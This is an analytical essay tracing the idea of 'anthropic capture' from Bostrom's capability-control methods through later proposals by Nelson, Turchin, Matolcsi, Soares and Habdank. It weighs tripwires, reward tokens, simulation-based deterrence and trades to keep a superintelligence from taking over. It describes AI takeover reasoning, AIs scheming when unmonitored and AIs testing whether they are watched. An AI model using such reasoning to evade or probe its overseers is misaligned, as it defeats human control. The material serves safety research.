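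Tripwires test the AI, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down if they detect danger. One example is a fake network socket for an AI that isn't supposed to want internet access. If the AI tries to use the socket, it triggers a shutdown. Bostrom calls this an "Ethernet port of Eden".

Incentive methods put the AI in a situation where cooperation serves its goals, whatever they are. Unlike tripwires, they work only if the AI knows what will happen to it when it misbehaves. The book treats anthropic capture as an incentive method and describes it in a box within that section, though *Superintelligence 13* lists it separately, as if it were a fifth method. The same post observes that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, without giving people a way to use its full abilities safely. This criticism leaves out incentive methods, since an AI that has reason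 to cooperate can work at full power.

Bostrom classes incentives as limits on capability, which may seem odd. He explains in an endnote that social pressure leaves the AI's final goals alone but prevents it from getting the benefits of defection without the penalties. Anthropic capture doesn't quite fit this description, because an AI that is in fact real could take over the world without penalty and holds back only because it doesn't know it is real. A commenter in the reading group suggested that incentives differ from both of Bostrom's classes, because they change the world so that different actions achieve the AI's goal. Anthropic capture doesn't fit that description either, since it works entirely through what the AI believes and leaves the real AI's world unchanged.

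### Why ordinary incentives fail against the strongest AI

The simplest incentives are those that already restrain people and organisations. Bostrom imagines a billionaire who sets up a charitable foundation that becomes more powerful than she is. Even if the foundation loses interest in her cause, it has reason to obey the law and pay its staff acceptably, because otherwise it might face fines or closure. An AI surrounded by others as strong as itself might have similar reasons to get along with them.

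These reasons no longer apply if the AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that nobody else can stop it from taking control of the world. A court can fine a foundation because the state behind the court is stronger than the foundation, but no state would be stronger than this AI. If AI improves quickly, the first system to pull ahead could gain this advantage before anyone else catches up.

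Several AIs might instead develop side by side and keep each other in check, although Bostrom thinks this could require careful coordination between projects unless progress is slow. Even if the AIs did check each other, each would use its share of power for its own goal. He compares this to a billionaire letting a random word generator choose her foundation's mission, which wouldn't endanger the species but would waste her money.

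The AI's makers could also offer rewards themselves, but this is difficult if they don't know what the AI wants. It might accept extreme risks for a small chance of controlling a large part of the universe, and offering it something better could take vast resources. Bostrom suggests giving the AI a goal that is easy to reward, such as that nobody ever presses a certain red button in a bunker. The button doesn't have to do anything, and could be made of Play-Doh. The AI only has to believe that the button is more likely to stay unpressed if it cooperates.

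A more refined version, which Bostrom credits to Carl Shulman, uses "cryptographic reward tokens". The project generates these secret sequences of numbers before it builds the AI, and gives the AI the goal of receiving them. It stores the tokens where it can quickly destroy them if the AI tries to seize them, and hands them out at a steady rate while the AI cooperates. Tricking itself into believing that it had received a token would not help the AI, because its goal is to receive actual tokens.

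The AI gets 99 per cent of its maximum utility from the first token, 99 per cent of what remains from the second, and so on. After two tokens it has 99.99 per cent of the maximum. It therefore places very little weight on the distant future and has little reason to risk the next token for a long-term plan. In Bostrom's example, the AI always estimates at least a 2 per cent risk of forfeiting the next token if it defects, and less than 1 per cent if it cooperates. He concludes that it would always cooperate.

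The AI would gain from rebelling only if it expected almost nothing from future cooperation. Suppose that it can still gain 100 units of utility, 99 from the next token and 1 from all the later ones together, and that it can never make up for a lost token. Defecting raises its risk of losing the next token by more than one percentage point, which reduces its expected utility by more than 0.99 units. In return, it could gain at most 1 unit, and only if defecting made every later token certain and cooperating made every one of them impossible.

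It is harder to make sure that the AI believes the 1 per cent and 2 per cent figures. Bostrom points out that people have an imperfect record of keeping promises. The AI might worry that its operator would change his mind, demand more, overlook its good work or become incapacitated. If these risks added up to more than the risk of seizing the tokens, it would do better to seize them. For an AI outside a box, he writes, seizing them might be "like taking candy from a baby". The scheme also assumes that people can judge whether the AI's work is in their interest.

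Except for the problem of judging the AI's work, these difficulties arise because whoever rewards the AI is weaker than it and lives in the same world. Bostrom then turns to anthropic capture, one of several "esoteric considerations" that might make incentives more workable than they first appear. An AI that can overpower everyone around it still can't take anything from whoever may be simulating its world.

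### Why a young superintelligence should doubt its world

Bostrom begins Box 8 by observing that many AIs already live in simulated worlds, such as chess games, texts and simple virtual realities. A mature superintelligence could build worlds that seemed as real to their inhabitants as ours does to us. It could also run the same world a vast number of times, with or without small variations. An intelligent inhabitant might not be able to tell that its world was simulated, but it could assign a probability to that possibility. According to the simulation argument, which Bostrom only mentions here, that probability could be substantial.

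He thinks this applies especially to early-stage superintelligences, which have not yet expanded into space. An AI that uses a small fraction of one planet's resources would take much less computing power to simulate than one that spans many galaxies. A mature civilisation could therefore simulate many early-stage AIs with a tiny part of its computing power, and the simulated ones could far outnumber the real ones.

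An AI that would take too much computing power to simulate could treat its own survival as evidence that it was real. The restriction to early-stage AIs also deals with this problem, because the AI has to decide whether to take over while it is still small and easy to simulate. If it holds back, it stays small and never gets this evidence. The restraint could therefore last a long time, although Bostrom doesn't draw this conclusion.

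The argument also needs a non-trivial fraction of mature civilisations to choose to run these simulations. Box 8 gives no reason why they would, but elsewhere in the book Bostrom suggests why a superintelligence might simulate conscious minds. It might want to learn from them, threaten or reward them to influence someone outside the simulation, or create them to make outside observers unsure whether they were simulated themselves.

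The last of these uses the same mechanism as Box 8, except that the AI now uses it on others. Bostrom cites Elga's paper in both places. Armstrong's boxed AI had made the same kind of threat in 2010. Bostrom lists these possibilities under "mind crime", the mistreatment of conscious minds inside a computer. Concern about mind crime is in tension with Box 8, because a simulation detailed enough to fool a superintelligence might contain conscious people, and a civilisation that worried about mistreating them might refuse to run it. If early-stage AIs expected most mature civilisations to refuse, they would have less reason to doubt that their own worlds were real.

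### Why the AI's goal matters

Whether an AI behaves depends on its goals as well as on the probability that it is simulated. Bostrom distinguishes between resource-insatiable goals, which an AI can always achieve more fully with more resources, and resource-satiable goals, which it can achieve almost completely with a limited amount.

His example of the first is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and values twice as many paperclips twice as highly. It can't affect the number of paperclips very much if it is in a simulation, but it could make an enormous difference if its world is real. Even if it is fairly sure that its world is simulated, it therefore acts much as though it were certain that its world is real.

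An AI with a modest goal, such as receiving a few reward tokens or creating 45 virtual paperclips, has as much to gain in a simulation as in reality, so it has no reason to discount the simulated case.

Some figures, which Bostrom leaves out, make the contrast clearer. Suppose each AI thinks there is a *p* = 0.9 chance that it is in a simulation, where the simulators would stop any takeover. The paperclip maximiser can make 10³⁰ paperclips if it is real and takes over, but at most 10¹⁰ if it cooperates, whether or not it is real. The other AI wants a single reward token. It is certain to get the token if it is real and takes over, and has a 95 per cent chance of getting it if it cooperates, whether or not it is real.

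| The AI's goal | Expected result of a takeover | Expected result of cooperation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | 10²⁹ paperclips | at most 10¹⁰ paperclips | take over |
| One reward token | 10 per cent chance of the token | 95 per cent chance of the token | cooperate |

The paperclip maximiser expects at least 10¹⁹ times as many paperclips from a takeover. It would cooperate only if it put its chance of being real below 1 in 10²⁰, so even an overwhelming case for the simulation hypothesis would not make it cooperate. Under the condition that applied to Nelson's promise, the other AI would cooperate if it put its chance of being simulated above 5 per cent.

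If the second AI were certain it was real, it would take over too, because that would raise its chance of getting the token from 95 to 100 per cent. So unless cooperation is at least as reliable as a takeover, a modest goal can restrain an AI with a decisive strategic advantage only if the AI also takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation.

In an endnote, Bostrom defends his assumption that reality offers more resources than a simulation. Every computation inside a simulation runs on a computer in the outer world, so the outer world has at least as much computing power as the simulation. It may also contain matter and energy that the simulators want for other purposes. He admits that this isn't a strict proof, because universes that contain simulations might be so much richer than other universes that the average simulated civilisation has more resources than the average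 real one. A paperclip maximiser that believed this would have to take its possible simulators much more seriously.

People have some influence over whether anthropic capture works, because it depends on the AI's goals. They can't create simulators in another universe, but they might be able to build an AI that wants something modest. Anthropic capture therefore relies on motivation selection, the other half of Bostrom's taxonomy. He openly combines capability control with motivation selection when he discusses reward tokens, his first example of a satiable goal in Box 8. Giving an AI a desire for certain numbers may be much easier than giving it human values, but its makers would still have to put a chosen goal into a superintelligence and keep it there. If they failed, the AI might well end up with an insatiable goal, and the simulators would have no influence over it.

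### What the simulators would have to want

The figures above assume that every simulator punishes a takeover, but Bostrom uses a weaker condition. An AI with a satiable goal may cooperate if it believes that, in most of the simulated worlds that match what it sees, it will get its reward for cooperating but not for trying to escape or acting against its creator's interests.

It could need much less than "most" if the other simulators simply didn't interfere. Take the AI that wants a token, with *p* still at 0.9, and let *f* be the fraction of simulations in which somebody stops a takeover. In the rest, a takeover succeeds as surely as it would in reality, so its overall chance of success is 1 − 0.9*f*. Cooperation still succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The AI therefore cooperates if

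1 − 0.9*f* < 0.95,

which means that *f* has to be greater than 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. Simulators who only watched would hardly weaken the effect, provided a small minority enforced the rule.

Simulators who wanted the opposite would be a much bigger problem. Suppose a tenth of the simulations withhold the token from an AI that cooperates, perhaps because the people running them want to study takeovers. Cooperation then succeeds only about 86 per cent of the time, and *f* has to rise above 15 per cent to compensate. If these simulators were more common than those who punish takeovers, the uncertainty that was supposed to restrain the AI would push it towards a takeover, even if it would otherwise have cooperated.

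Bostrom states only as a condition that the AI would expect simulators to favour cooperation, and he gives no argument that it would. In an endnote to an earlier chapter, he makes the more general claim that the simulation hypothesis could give a superintelligence various reasons for action "depending on the agent's guesses" about which simulations are most likely. He does not presume there that the AI's guesses would help humans.

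He makes a bolder claim about how strong the restraint would be if the condition held. An AI that really could achieve more by taking over the world might still decide against it. He quotes Hamlet's lines about conscience making cowards of us all, and ends the box by claiming that "a mere line in the sand", backed by a simulator who doesn't exist, could restrain an AI better than a thick steel door.

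Bostrom is much more cautious in the sentence's endnote. He writes that other esoteric considerations might bear on the matter, that nobody has fully analysed their implications, and that they might turn out to be crucially important. But he thinks people are unlikely to work out what these considerations mean in practice until they have made some progress on the more ordinary problems that fill most of the book.

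### Bostrom and Nelson compared

Both men describe an AI that could destroy humanity but holds back because it thinks it might be a copy running on somebody's computer, though they differ on almost everything that would make the AI believe this.

| | Nelson's AI deterrence | Bostrom's anthropic capture |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the simulation | A friendly AI that humans built in a different history | Any mature civilisation that chooses to |
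| Whether it needs a promise | Yes, made in public before the rogue AI exists | No |
| How the AI learns what earns a reward | It reads the promise, or works out what promise a friendly AI would choose | It guesses what its simulators want |
| What people have to do | Make the promise and later keep it | Nothing, though a satiable goal would help |
| The author's confidence | A small but not negligible chance of success | No estimate; a possibility that needs more analysis |

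Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on people keeping their word once they were safe, which was the practical difficulty that troubled Nelson most. It also doesn't require humanity to have had a good chance of building a friendly AI. The simulators might have nothing to do with humanity, so an AI could consider human success impossible and still suspect that it was in a simulation.

Nelson's promise was meant to give the AI a reason to connect being simulated with sparing people, but Bostrom's proposal doesn't provide one. Bostrom's AI has to rely on its own theory of why advanced civilisations would simulate AIs like itself. It might conclude that they want it to cooperate with its makers, or to win, or to do something no human has thought of.

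The two proposals could work together. A credible promise like Nelson's would give Bostrom's AI some evidence about at least one kind of simulator. On the figures above, a small minority of simulators who punished takeovers might be enough to deter it if the rest were indifferent. Bostrom doesn't consider this combination, and Box 8 includes neither a promise nor a plan for humans to run the simulations themselves.

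However, each proposal suits much the same kind of goal. In Bostrom's terms, Nelson's first rogue AI had a satiable goal, and his 2012 list of failures included an AI with an insatiable one. Bostrom centred his analysis on this difference. He concluded that an insatiable AI might behave much as if it were certain it was real, whereas the LessWrong discussions had suggested that such an AI might still make a very small concession if people offered enough in return.

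### Whether Bostrom knew of Nelson's proposal

Despite the similarity, *Superintelligence* contains no evidence that Bostrom got the idea from Nelson. For Box 8, Bostrom cites his own paper on the simulation argument, Elga's on Dr. Evil, and a 2010 paper by Shulman on how the effect depends on the AI's values. He doesn't mention Nelson in the chapter's notes or the bibliography, or thank him in the acknowledgements.

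Bostrom may have heard of the proposal despite the omission. He writes in the acknowledgements that his influences are "too many to fully document", and his circle overlapped with Nelson's. He thanks Yudkowsky, whose views had been argued over at length on SL4, and Armstrong, whose post about the boxed AI had reminded a LessWrong user of Nelson's idea. He also cites Vassar and de Blanc, who had both commented on Nelson's blog, for work on other subjects. Any of them could have mentioned the proposal to him, but nothing in the book indicates that anyone did.

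Bostrom could also have reached the idea more simply, from his own 2003 speculation about simulators who judge the people they simulate. He only had to replace the people with an AI and consider its goals to arrive at Box 8.

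## 2014 to 2026: How the idea was received and reused

In December 2014 an online reading group reached the start of Bostrom's chapter 9. Its discussion post, *Superintelligence 13*, covered anthropic capture in one line, saying only that the AI will try to earn its simulators' reward. Only two comments discussed the idea, and commenters wrote far more about the other methods. One described an elaborate scheme for stunting an AI by making it afraid of programming languages. Several debated whether an AI would be safe if it had to stop for instructions after every 1 per cent of progress.

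The longer one complained of "surprisingly little discussion" of what friendly and unfriendly AIs would do if they thought it 25, 50 or 75 per cent likely that they were in a simulation. The commenter found this odd because many people who worked on friendly AI took Bostrom's simulation argument seriously in conversation, and because the argument should be stronger for an AI than for a human, for three reasons:

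- An AI knows that it runs as code. People can doubt that a computer could produce a mind like theirs.
- An AI is much closer to being able to build a simulation. It may already know how, or know where to look to find out within three weeks.
- An AI can better judge whether civilisations that could run such simulations would do so. It understands its own motives, and if it is a gifted strategist, it can work out whether a ban on simulations would hold.

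The first reason helps because it removes Bostrom's assumption that a computer could be conscious. The other two could help or hurt. An AI that worked out that advanced civilisations ban such simulations would have better grounds than any human for thinking its world was real.

The second comment asked why anyone should consider anthropic capture more likely than "misanthropic capture". An AI that wants to please its simulators has no reason to assume that they share human values. Nobody replied, although Bostrom's Box 8 had left the same question open. The EA Forum's short entry on the term also mentions behaviour that simulators will reward but does not specify it. The writers who reused the idea over the next twelve years each needed a way to make the AI expect simulators who care about people.

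### A message for the AI to read

Another member of the reading group warned that a capable AI would find their discussion, so no safety measure could depend on the AI not knowing about it. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) tries to make use of this by addressing the AI directly. It asks the AI to rely on the latest version that Turchin has authorised. He wrote it mainly for a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but isn't yet superintelligent.

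Turchin expects such an AI to read everything people have written about self-improving machines. Much of this literature describes how an AI could trick its way out of its box, copy itself across the Internet and build its own infrastructure. He worries that a Young AI might mistake these warnings for recommendations, and he wants to give it something better to read.

Others had also tried to influence future AIs. J. Storrs Hall began a 2007 book with an open letter urging future AIs to keep their consciences, which would help them cooperate with each other. The artist George Widener makes pictures out of digits that he thinks only a future AI could solve, and he hopes it will find people entertaining enough to keep. Turchin considers Nelson's promise the most explicit attempt, and he builds on it after naming its weak points. The rogue AI may not believe that Nelson will have access to a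 friendly AI in 2050, that the friendly AI could model it, or that anyone will ever build a friendly AI.

Turchin's version therefore requires only that the AI suspect somebody is testing its benevolence, without any promise being made. The test may take place in a simulation inside another simulation, and so on for an unknown number of levels. The tester could be a friendly AI carrying out Nelson's plan or a self-improving AI checking how its own future versions would behave. Earlier writers had considered nested virtual worlds only as extra layers of confinement, but here the nesting affects what the AI believes. If it detects one simulation and breaks out, it still can't be sure the testing is over, because the world outside may be the next test.

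This only partly answers the question about misanthropic capture. An AI that plans to build smarter successors has a reason to prefer ones that respect their makers, and it might guess that other minds have the same reason. But it might equally expect them to test for competence, or for loyalty to the tester. Nelson's AI could read what its simulators wanted. Turchin stops relying on a particular simulator, so his version loses some of that clarity.

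Beyond survival, he also asks the AI to imitate a benevolent AI with a small part of its resources, perhaps a millionth. For an AI that controlled a galaxy, that would be the energy of about 100,000 stars, enough for what he calls a good galactic empire. He argues that this would raise the AI's chance of survival by more than a millionth, so the AI would gain more than it gave up.

That comparison works for an AI that mainly wants to survive. It is much weaker for Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which acts much as though its world were real. If 99 per cent of the improvement in its chances came from simulated worlds, the maximiser might reasonably ignore nearly all of that improvement.

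Turchin admits that much of his message resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile. He offers around 40 independent arguments and thinks each has only a small probability of being true. An AI could object that small probabilities on opposite sides cancel out, since there is also a small chance that humans will rebel. He answers that killing everyone is irreversible, while an AI that spares people can change its mind later. This is a decent reason to delay, though it assumes that the AI loses very little by waiting.

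The message undermines its friendly tone by including "philosophical landmines", hard problems that might halt an AI forever, and advising the AI not to read about them until it has acted on the rest. An AI that noticed this might well treat the whole document as attempted sabotage. Turchin estimates that publishing the text improves humanity's chances by about 1 per cent.

A LessWrong user took the reliance on small probabilities further by asking whether Pascal's mugging could control an advanced AI. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a minuscule chance he is telling the truth seems to justify handing over your wallet. The user thought this was very similar to anthropic capture, except that a mugging might work even on an AI that was almost sure the story was false, while anthropic capture needs an AI that takes seriously the idea that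 it is in a simulation.

In reply, somebody posted Nelson's original message from 2007. Turchin mentioned his own text but called Nelson the pioneer. The user had suggested looking for the best message to send, biasing the AI's reasoning so that a mugging would work on it, or including examples of AIs that give in in its training data. The user also saw the drawback that other people could mug the AI too. An AI that spares humanity for a one in a trillion chance of a vast reward would also destroy humanity if someone offered it a slightly larger one.

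### Whether survivors could buy mercy for the rest

The most detailed argument over the mechanism began with a question about decision theory. In 2022 Nate Soares argued that a rogue AI would spare people only if doing so got it more of what it wanted, not out of a general spirit of cooperation between rational agents. He also rejected attempts to fool it with simulations. He allowed that some copies of our world might be running on somebody's computer, but saw no particular reason to think that their owners would reward an AI for "being nice to the monkeys".

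David Matolcsi replied in 2024 with *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, which takes the word "bamboozle" from Soares. Matolcsi proposes offering the AI ten planets in exchange for Earth. LessWrong users had discussed this kind of trade in 2010, but he specifies much more precisely what the AI has to do and when.

First, the AI must make sure that nobody builds a dangerous rival, while otherwise leaving people unharmed. It must then rewrite its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and it must do so before it is intelligent enough to have a good chance of telling whether its world is real. Afterwards it may conquer the rest of the universe. As it spreads across the galaxies, it will grow more confident that nobody could be simulating all this, but by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

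Nelson had already asked his rogue AI to rewrite its code, which would keep it from resuming its takeover once it stopped suspecting it was in a simulation. Matolcsi adds a deadline, so the AI only has to stay in doubt long enough to make one permanent change to itself. He also counts the AI as having failed if it starts testing the simulation hypothesis before making the change, as he does if it starts killing people.

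The simulators stop an AI that fails, but they don't punish it and probably give it a server to run on. Matolcsi wants every simulated AI to end up glad to have been created. His reasons are partly moral, but a reward without punishment is also harder to classify as a threat, and Soares had argued that a sufficiently rational agent refuses to give in to threats.

He proposes giving the AI the full ten planets if it leaves everyone alone, and fewer in proportion to the number of people it kills while taking over. It would still get two planets if it permanently spared some free human population. It would also get two if it killed everyone but ran their uploaded minds, provided the copies turn out to have experiences like the originals. It could get ten more for improvements to Earth that the inhabitants don't object to.

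Matolcsi's answer to misanthropic capture is that an AI about to take over Earth would ask who might want to simulate that moment. He thinks the descendants of a successful humanity would be one of the most obvious candidates. The post itself is then evidence of what those descendants would reward. He grants that hypotheses about simulators with other motives could outweigh this one, but doubts that many would be as plausible.

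An AI that only wants to survive or finish some bounded task could do even better, and people could ask more of it. Matolcsi would guarantee it success in the simulation if it hands power to a successor that shares human values and will protect the old AI. If it merely spares people, it would have a 50 per cent chance of success, and if it harms them unnecessarily, at most 25 per cent.

The arithmetic is the same as for Nelson's promise. Let *p* be the AI's probability that it is simulated and *x* the extra risk of failure it would run in the real world by handing over power instead of merely sparing people. Handing over is the better choice if

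0.5*p* > (1 − *p*) × *x*.

If the AI thinks there is an even chance that it is simulated, it should accept any extra risk below 50 per cent. If it puts the chance at one in ten, the limit is about 5.6 per cent. Matolcsi worries that the AI could instead conquer the universe, run many simulations of its own youth and grant long life to all the copies. He admits that he doesn't know how to reason about this.

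### What a year's delay would cost

By leaving people alone, the AI may give up far more than one planet. The fastest way to expand into space might be to turn all of Earth into a factory for space probes, which would kill everyone on it. Sparing people would then delay the AI, and the expansion of the universe would put distant galaxies permanently out of its reach in the meantime.

Matolcsi takes his figures from the philosopher Toby Ord. A year's delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If expanding alien civilisations are also taking territory, he puts the loss at no more than one part in a hundred million. Either loss is far more than ten planets, but still a tiny fraction of what a successful humanity would own.

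How much survivors have to offer depends on *q*, the chance of the friendly scenario, in which humanity succeeds. By the formula from the 2010 trade, the amount is the AI's loss multiplied by (1 − *q*)/*q*. The table applies this formula to a one-year delay, assuming that the AI values resources in proportion to their amount and that friendly and rogue worlds are equal in size.

| Chance of the friendly scenario (*q*) | Share of their universe that survivors must offer, without rival aliens | The same, with rival aliens |
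|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 part in 560 million | 1 part in 11 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 part in 5 million | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 part in 5,000 | 1 part in 100 |
| 1 in 10 billion | twice everything they own | 100 times everything they own |

Matolcsi believes that enough people care about their friends and families to fund payments of up to about one part in ten million "quite easily". That covers only the first row. Nelson's limit of one part in 100,000 would barely cover the second. At longer odds, survivors would have to make a real sacrifice, and at one in 10 billion the deal is impossible.

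The delay may be shorter than a year, or may not matter. Matolcsi points out that a prudent AI would want to think hard before launching probes it could lose control of, and that it could build its factories on Mars in the meantime. If it needed that time anyway, it would again give up little by sparing Earth.

### Seventy-five coin tosses

As the table shows, *q* is the most important number in the dispute, and Soares thought it could be extremely small. He distinguished a person's uncertainty about the future from the share of possible histories in which things go well. Someone who hasn't worked out whether a large number is prime may think the chance is 20 per cent, but it doesn't follow that the number is prime in a fifth of all possible histories. Similarly, the difficulty of the problem and the competence of the people working on it may already settle whether humanity succeeds. If so,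 nearly every history that branches off from the present will end the same way.

Soares pictured the branching in terms of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which chance events at the smallest scale split history into branches that all exist. If people are 75 fair coin tosses away from success, they succeed in only one branch in 2⁷⁵, and the survivors would have to give up nearly 4 × 10²² stars for each star they wanted the AI to leave alone. He thought they would struggle to get even one star in exchange for everything they had.

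Matolcsi answered that a rogue AI should consider all the civilisations similar enough to ours that somebody in them would come up with the same proposal, including those that diverged from our history 200 years ago, not just those that diverge from today onwards. Some of these may have been much better prepared.

The two continued in the comments, where a third person used Soares's own career to argue against him. The commenter argued that whether a particular researcher is born depends on small accidents. If one researcher's work lowers the risk by even one part in 10 billion, then a single accident decades ago changed the odds by at least that much, which is far more than one part in 2⁷⁵. Anyone who thought the outcome was as fixed as Soares suggested should presumably stop working on AI safety and buy mosquito nets instead.

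Soares conceded part of this, writing that 75 coin tosses starting fifty years ago would very likely be enough, because they could change who was born. The number marked the point at which a whole universe is no longer enough to trade for a star, and he had never meant it as an estimate. He had applied it confidently only to people who can already hear the AI's self-replicating factories approaching. For tosses starting in 2024, his best guess was still that success would take more than 75, but he hadn't thought about it in detail.

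The remaining disagreement is about motive. Survivors from a branch that split off last year would be rescuing their own friends, but may be too rare to offer enough in a trade. Survivors from a branch that split off a century ago may be common enough, but they would be rescuing strangers, and could choose from a great many other doomed populations. Matolcsi thinks that only the ratio of saved to doomed worlds matters. That ratio does determine how much the survivors would have to offer, but it doesn't show that those who are common enough to make the trade would want to. The argument from Soares's career, taken at its minimum, only raises the odds to one in 10 billion, the hopeless last row of the table, and the person who made the argument acknowledged that such odds would be rough for a trade.

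Matolcsi suggests three more ideas for cases where humanity is unlikely to succeed. Survivors could simulate civilisations even less competent than ours, so that an AI facing an incompetent humanity might think that better-prepared ones exist elsewhere. They could simulate smaller universes, so that an AI would suspect that the world outside was vast and that even a small share of it was worth having. Or they could tamper with the simulated AI's reasoning until it wrongly concluded that humans never succeed. A real AI that reached the same conclusion would then have to doubt it. Matolcsi has moral qualms about the tampering. All three ideas change what an AI believes about the odds, but none gives the survivors more planets to offer it.

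### Rival offers and rival simulations

Other parties could make offers too. Soares imagined an AI that wants staples, in some other doomed history, offering to use two of its planets for paperclips if the paperclip maximiser uses one for staples. If that AI's history is more common than the one in which humans survive, its offer may be the better one. People would then have to outbid every such AI for the use of Earth.

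Matolcsi had an answer to at least some of these rivals. Many humans would gladly offer more for their own planet than it is worth, but an AI that values all planets equally would never do this for any planet. The answer is less convincing if rivals can make a good offer without exceeding the planet's worth, which is the case Soares described.

Another commenter objected that "two can play this game". A rogue AI that has won can also simulate its own youth, and it needs far fewer simulations than humans do if it was always likely to win. If humans had a one in a thousand chance of winning and would then run 1,000 copies, there would be on average one human-run copy for every history. The AI would then need to run only about 100 copies to make its younger self 99 per cent sure that no human is watching.

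This would defeat a scheme that worked purely by making the AI feel watched, but it has less effect on a trade. An AI that counts only real paperclips gains and loses nothing in a simulation whose owner pays no reward, so it can ignore those copies. It still has to compare what it loses in the real world with what humans pay in theirs, and neither amount has changed. The commenter reached much the same view, thinking that a well-designed AI should probably consider only its chance of winning and the size of the payment, not the number of simulations.

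Soares agreed that the simulations added nothing, and others in the thread called them a distraction. Matolcsi accepted this for an AI with a sophisticated decision theory but thought people on the forum were too confident that the first AI to take over would have one. He argued that a cruder AI might ignore a trade with another history but still take seriously the possibility that it was in a simulation. Since the total is ten million planets whether one copy receives them all or a million copies get ten each, he would spread them out and try to influence both kinds of AI.

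He also insisted that he wasn't tricking anybody. Despite the title, he wrote in a footnote, the plan is just people in luckier worlds paying to save people in unluckier ones. Anthropic capture had by then become a supporting argument. Bostrom's "line in the sand" relied on the AI's doubt about whether it was in a simulation, while the new plan relied entirely on payment to persuade the AIs that Soares had in mind.

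### Whether the survivors would want to pay

Soares gave another reason why survivors might prefer to keep all their resources in their own universe. He guessed that one big universe is more than twice as much fun as two small ones, since people get more out of life together than apart.

Matolcsi found this baffling and a little dishonest. Soares and Yudkowsky were known for telling people that AI would very probably kill their children. If they also believed that committing a billionth of humanity's future resources could greatly reduce that risk, but opposed doing so because they might find something more fun to do with the planets, he thought they should say so. He also noted that the survivors wouldn't all have to agree, since a small minority who cared about the doomed worlds could contribute from their own share.

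Several commenters doubted that anyone could commit to this in advance, which was the same objection as Nelson's "credibility gap". One compared Matolcsi to a child who vows to spend all his money on comic books if he ever gets rich, then ignores the vow as an adult. Matolcsi replied that a child who solemnly promised to spend a hundred-millionth of his future wealth on action figures would probably keep his word, and that he was asking for no more than this.

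The commenter wasn't persuaded, arguing that a rich adult hardly notices the loss because extra money brings him less and less happiness, but a future utilitarian who can turn every planet into more happy lives would feel the loss of each one in full. Someone else advised against any firm commitment, since deals across histories are poorly understood and potentially dangerous, and suggested promising only to think about it carefully when the time came. Matolcsi feared that if he did so, his future self, with his friends safe and a million years gone by, might discover that he had been a total utilitarian all along. As a compromise, he proposed to go through with the plan unless serious new drawbacks emerged or the known ones turned out very different from how they seemed in 2024.

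Even a successful deal would offer only limited protection. An AI racing to take over before a rival does might use weapons of mass destruction, because a better chance at the whole universe would be worth more to it than the planets it would forfeit for killing people. Matolcsi also notes that, since his simulators would refuse to create a being that can never be glad it exists, an AI that found itself permanently miserable could conclude that it was real and do as it pleased. A cleverer AI might build a miserable creature to see whether anyone stopped it. Matolcsi warns the AI that the simulators "will not be amused" by this, which he classes as forbidden testing.

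Neither man changed his overall view. Matolcsi considered his argument a strong case against anyone who puts the chance of AI killing literally everyone above 80 per cent. Soares still thought it fair to say that AI will kill us all, with a footnote about exotic scenarios. His top guess for how a few human minds might be saved was that aliens in our own universe would buy stored copies of them from the AI. Judging by the exchange, Matolcsi made the stronger case on whether a payment could work in principle. He didn't show that enough payers exist, and no argument about simulations could show that.

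Forum posts still linked to his post in February 2026, including one on whether reward-seeking AIs would respond to distant incentives. Another, from May 2025, was about whether civilisations should randomise if one survivor can rescue the others. Randomising would at least address Soares's worry about *q*, because if people chose between rival safety strategies by a quantum coin toss, a single bad choice couldn't doom every branch.

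### Simulation Theology

All these proposals leave the AI to decide how likely it is that it's in a simulation. Habdank (2026), in the February preprint *A testable framework for AI alignment*, would train it to believe that it is in one. He calls this worldview for AI systems "Simulation Theology" and says explicitly that he isn't making a claim about reality. He wants to know whether an AI that held the belief would deceive people less.

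He starts from an analogy with psychopaths, who according to the clinical literature he cites can behave well under supervision and stop when it ends. He sees the same pattern in AI models that comply during tests and scheme when they detect no monitoring. He argues that belief in a God who sees everything restrains even people with psychopathic traits, because they never think they are alone. His main citation is an experiment in which reminders of God made people behave better in an anonymous economic game, which does not show that faith reforms psychopaths. He acknowledges exceptions among subgroups and advises caution in applying the findings to machines.

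Habdank models his replacement for God on the way engineers train robots. They run thousands of virtual robots in parallel, pool what the robots learn in a shared neural network, and then load the network into a physical body. In Simulation Theology, our universe is such a training run and humanity is the robot. A "Higher-Level Optimizer" outside the simulation wants to use the collective human mind for work in its own world, and each human life supplies training data.

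The worldview has ten elements, and Habdank includes each to close a particular loophole. The optimizer sees everything, so deception is useless. Humanity is the point of the simulation, so an AI that destroyed it would give the optimizer reason to shut down the simulation, including the AI. Human lives have to be free and varied to be useful as data, which rules out keeping people in identical comfortable cages. The AI can never leave the simulation, so it gains nothing by taking humanity's place. It also doesn't know exactly what the optimizer is aiming for, which should discourage it from forcing humanity towards a supposed ideal.

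Other elements let the optimizer intervene in milder ways than a shutdown, by nudging improbable events or, rarely, breaking the laws of physics. The AI is supposed to find signs of such interventions in the world, such as humanity's lucky survival so far.

This is a version of anthropic capture in which the story specifies whom the simulator values and why, which rules out misanthropic capture by stipulation. Turchin had already noted a more conventional attempt from 2017, in which the LessWrong user Darklight suggested that an AI should assume a benevolent superintelligence already rules the universe and look to the most popular human religion for its values. Habdank thinks a story about optimisation and training would suit a machine better than one that evolved for human minds.

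However, the story has its own flaw. In real robotics, the simulation is no longer needed once the network is good enough. An AI that feared being switched off would then have a reason to keep humanity's training from ever finishing, perhaps by quietly ensuring that people learned as little as possible. The AI might hesitate because it didn't know the optimizer's exact aims, but it would still have that motive.

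Habdank outlines four phases of testing:

1. Fine-tune an existing model such as Llama on scenarios built around the worldview, then measure its honesty and look for references to the optimizer in its reasoning.
2. Examine the model's internal workings for traces of the new concepts, and check whether they survive hostile prompts.
3. Write the worldview into a "constitution", a list of principles used in training, and compare the result with standard methods.
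4. Include the worldview in a model's training from the beginning.

Success would mean fewer deceptions, consistent reasoning, and almost no gap between what the model does and what it values. The preprint reports no results from any of the four phases.

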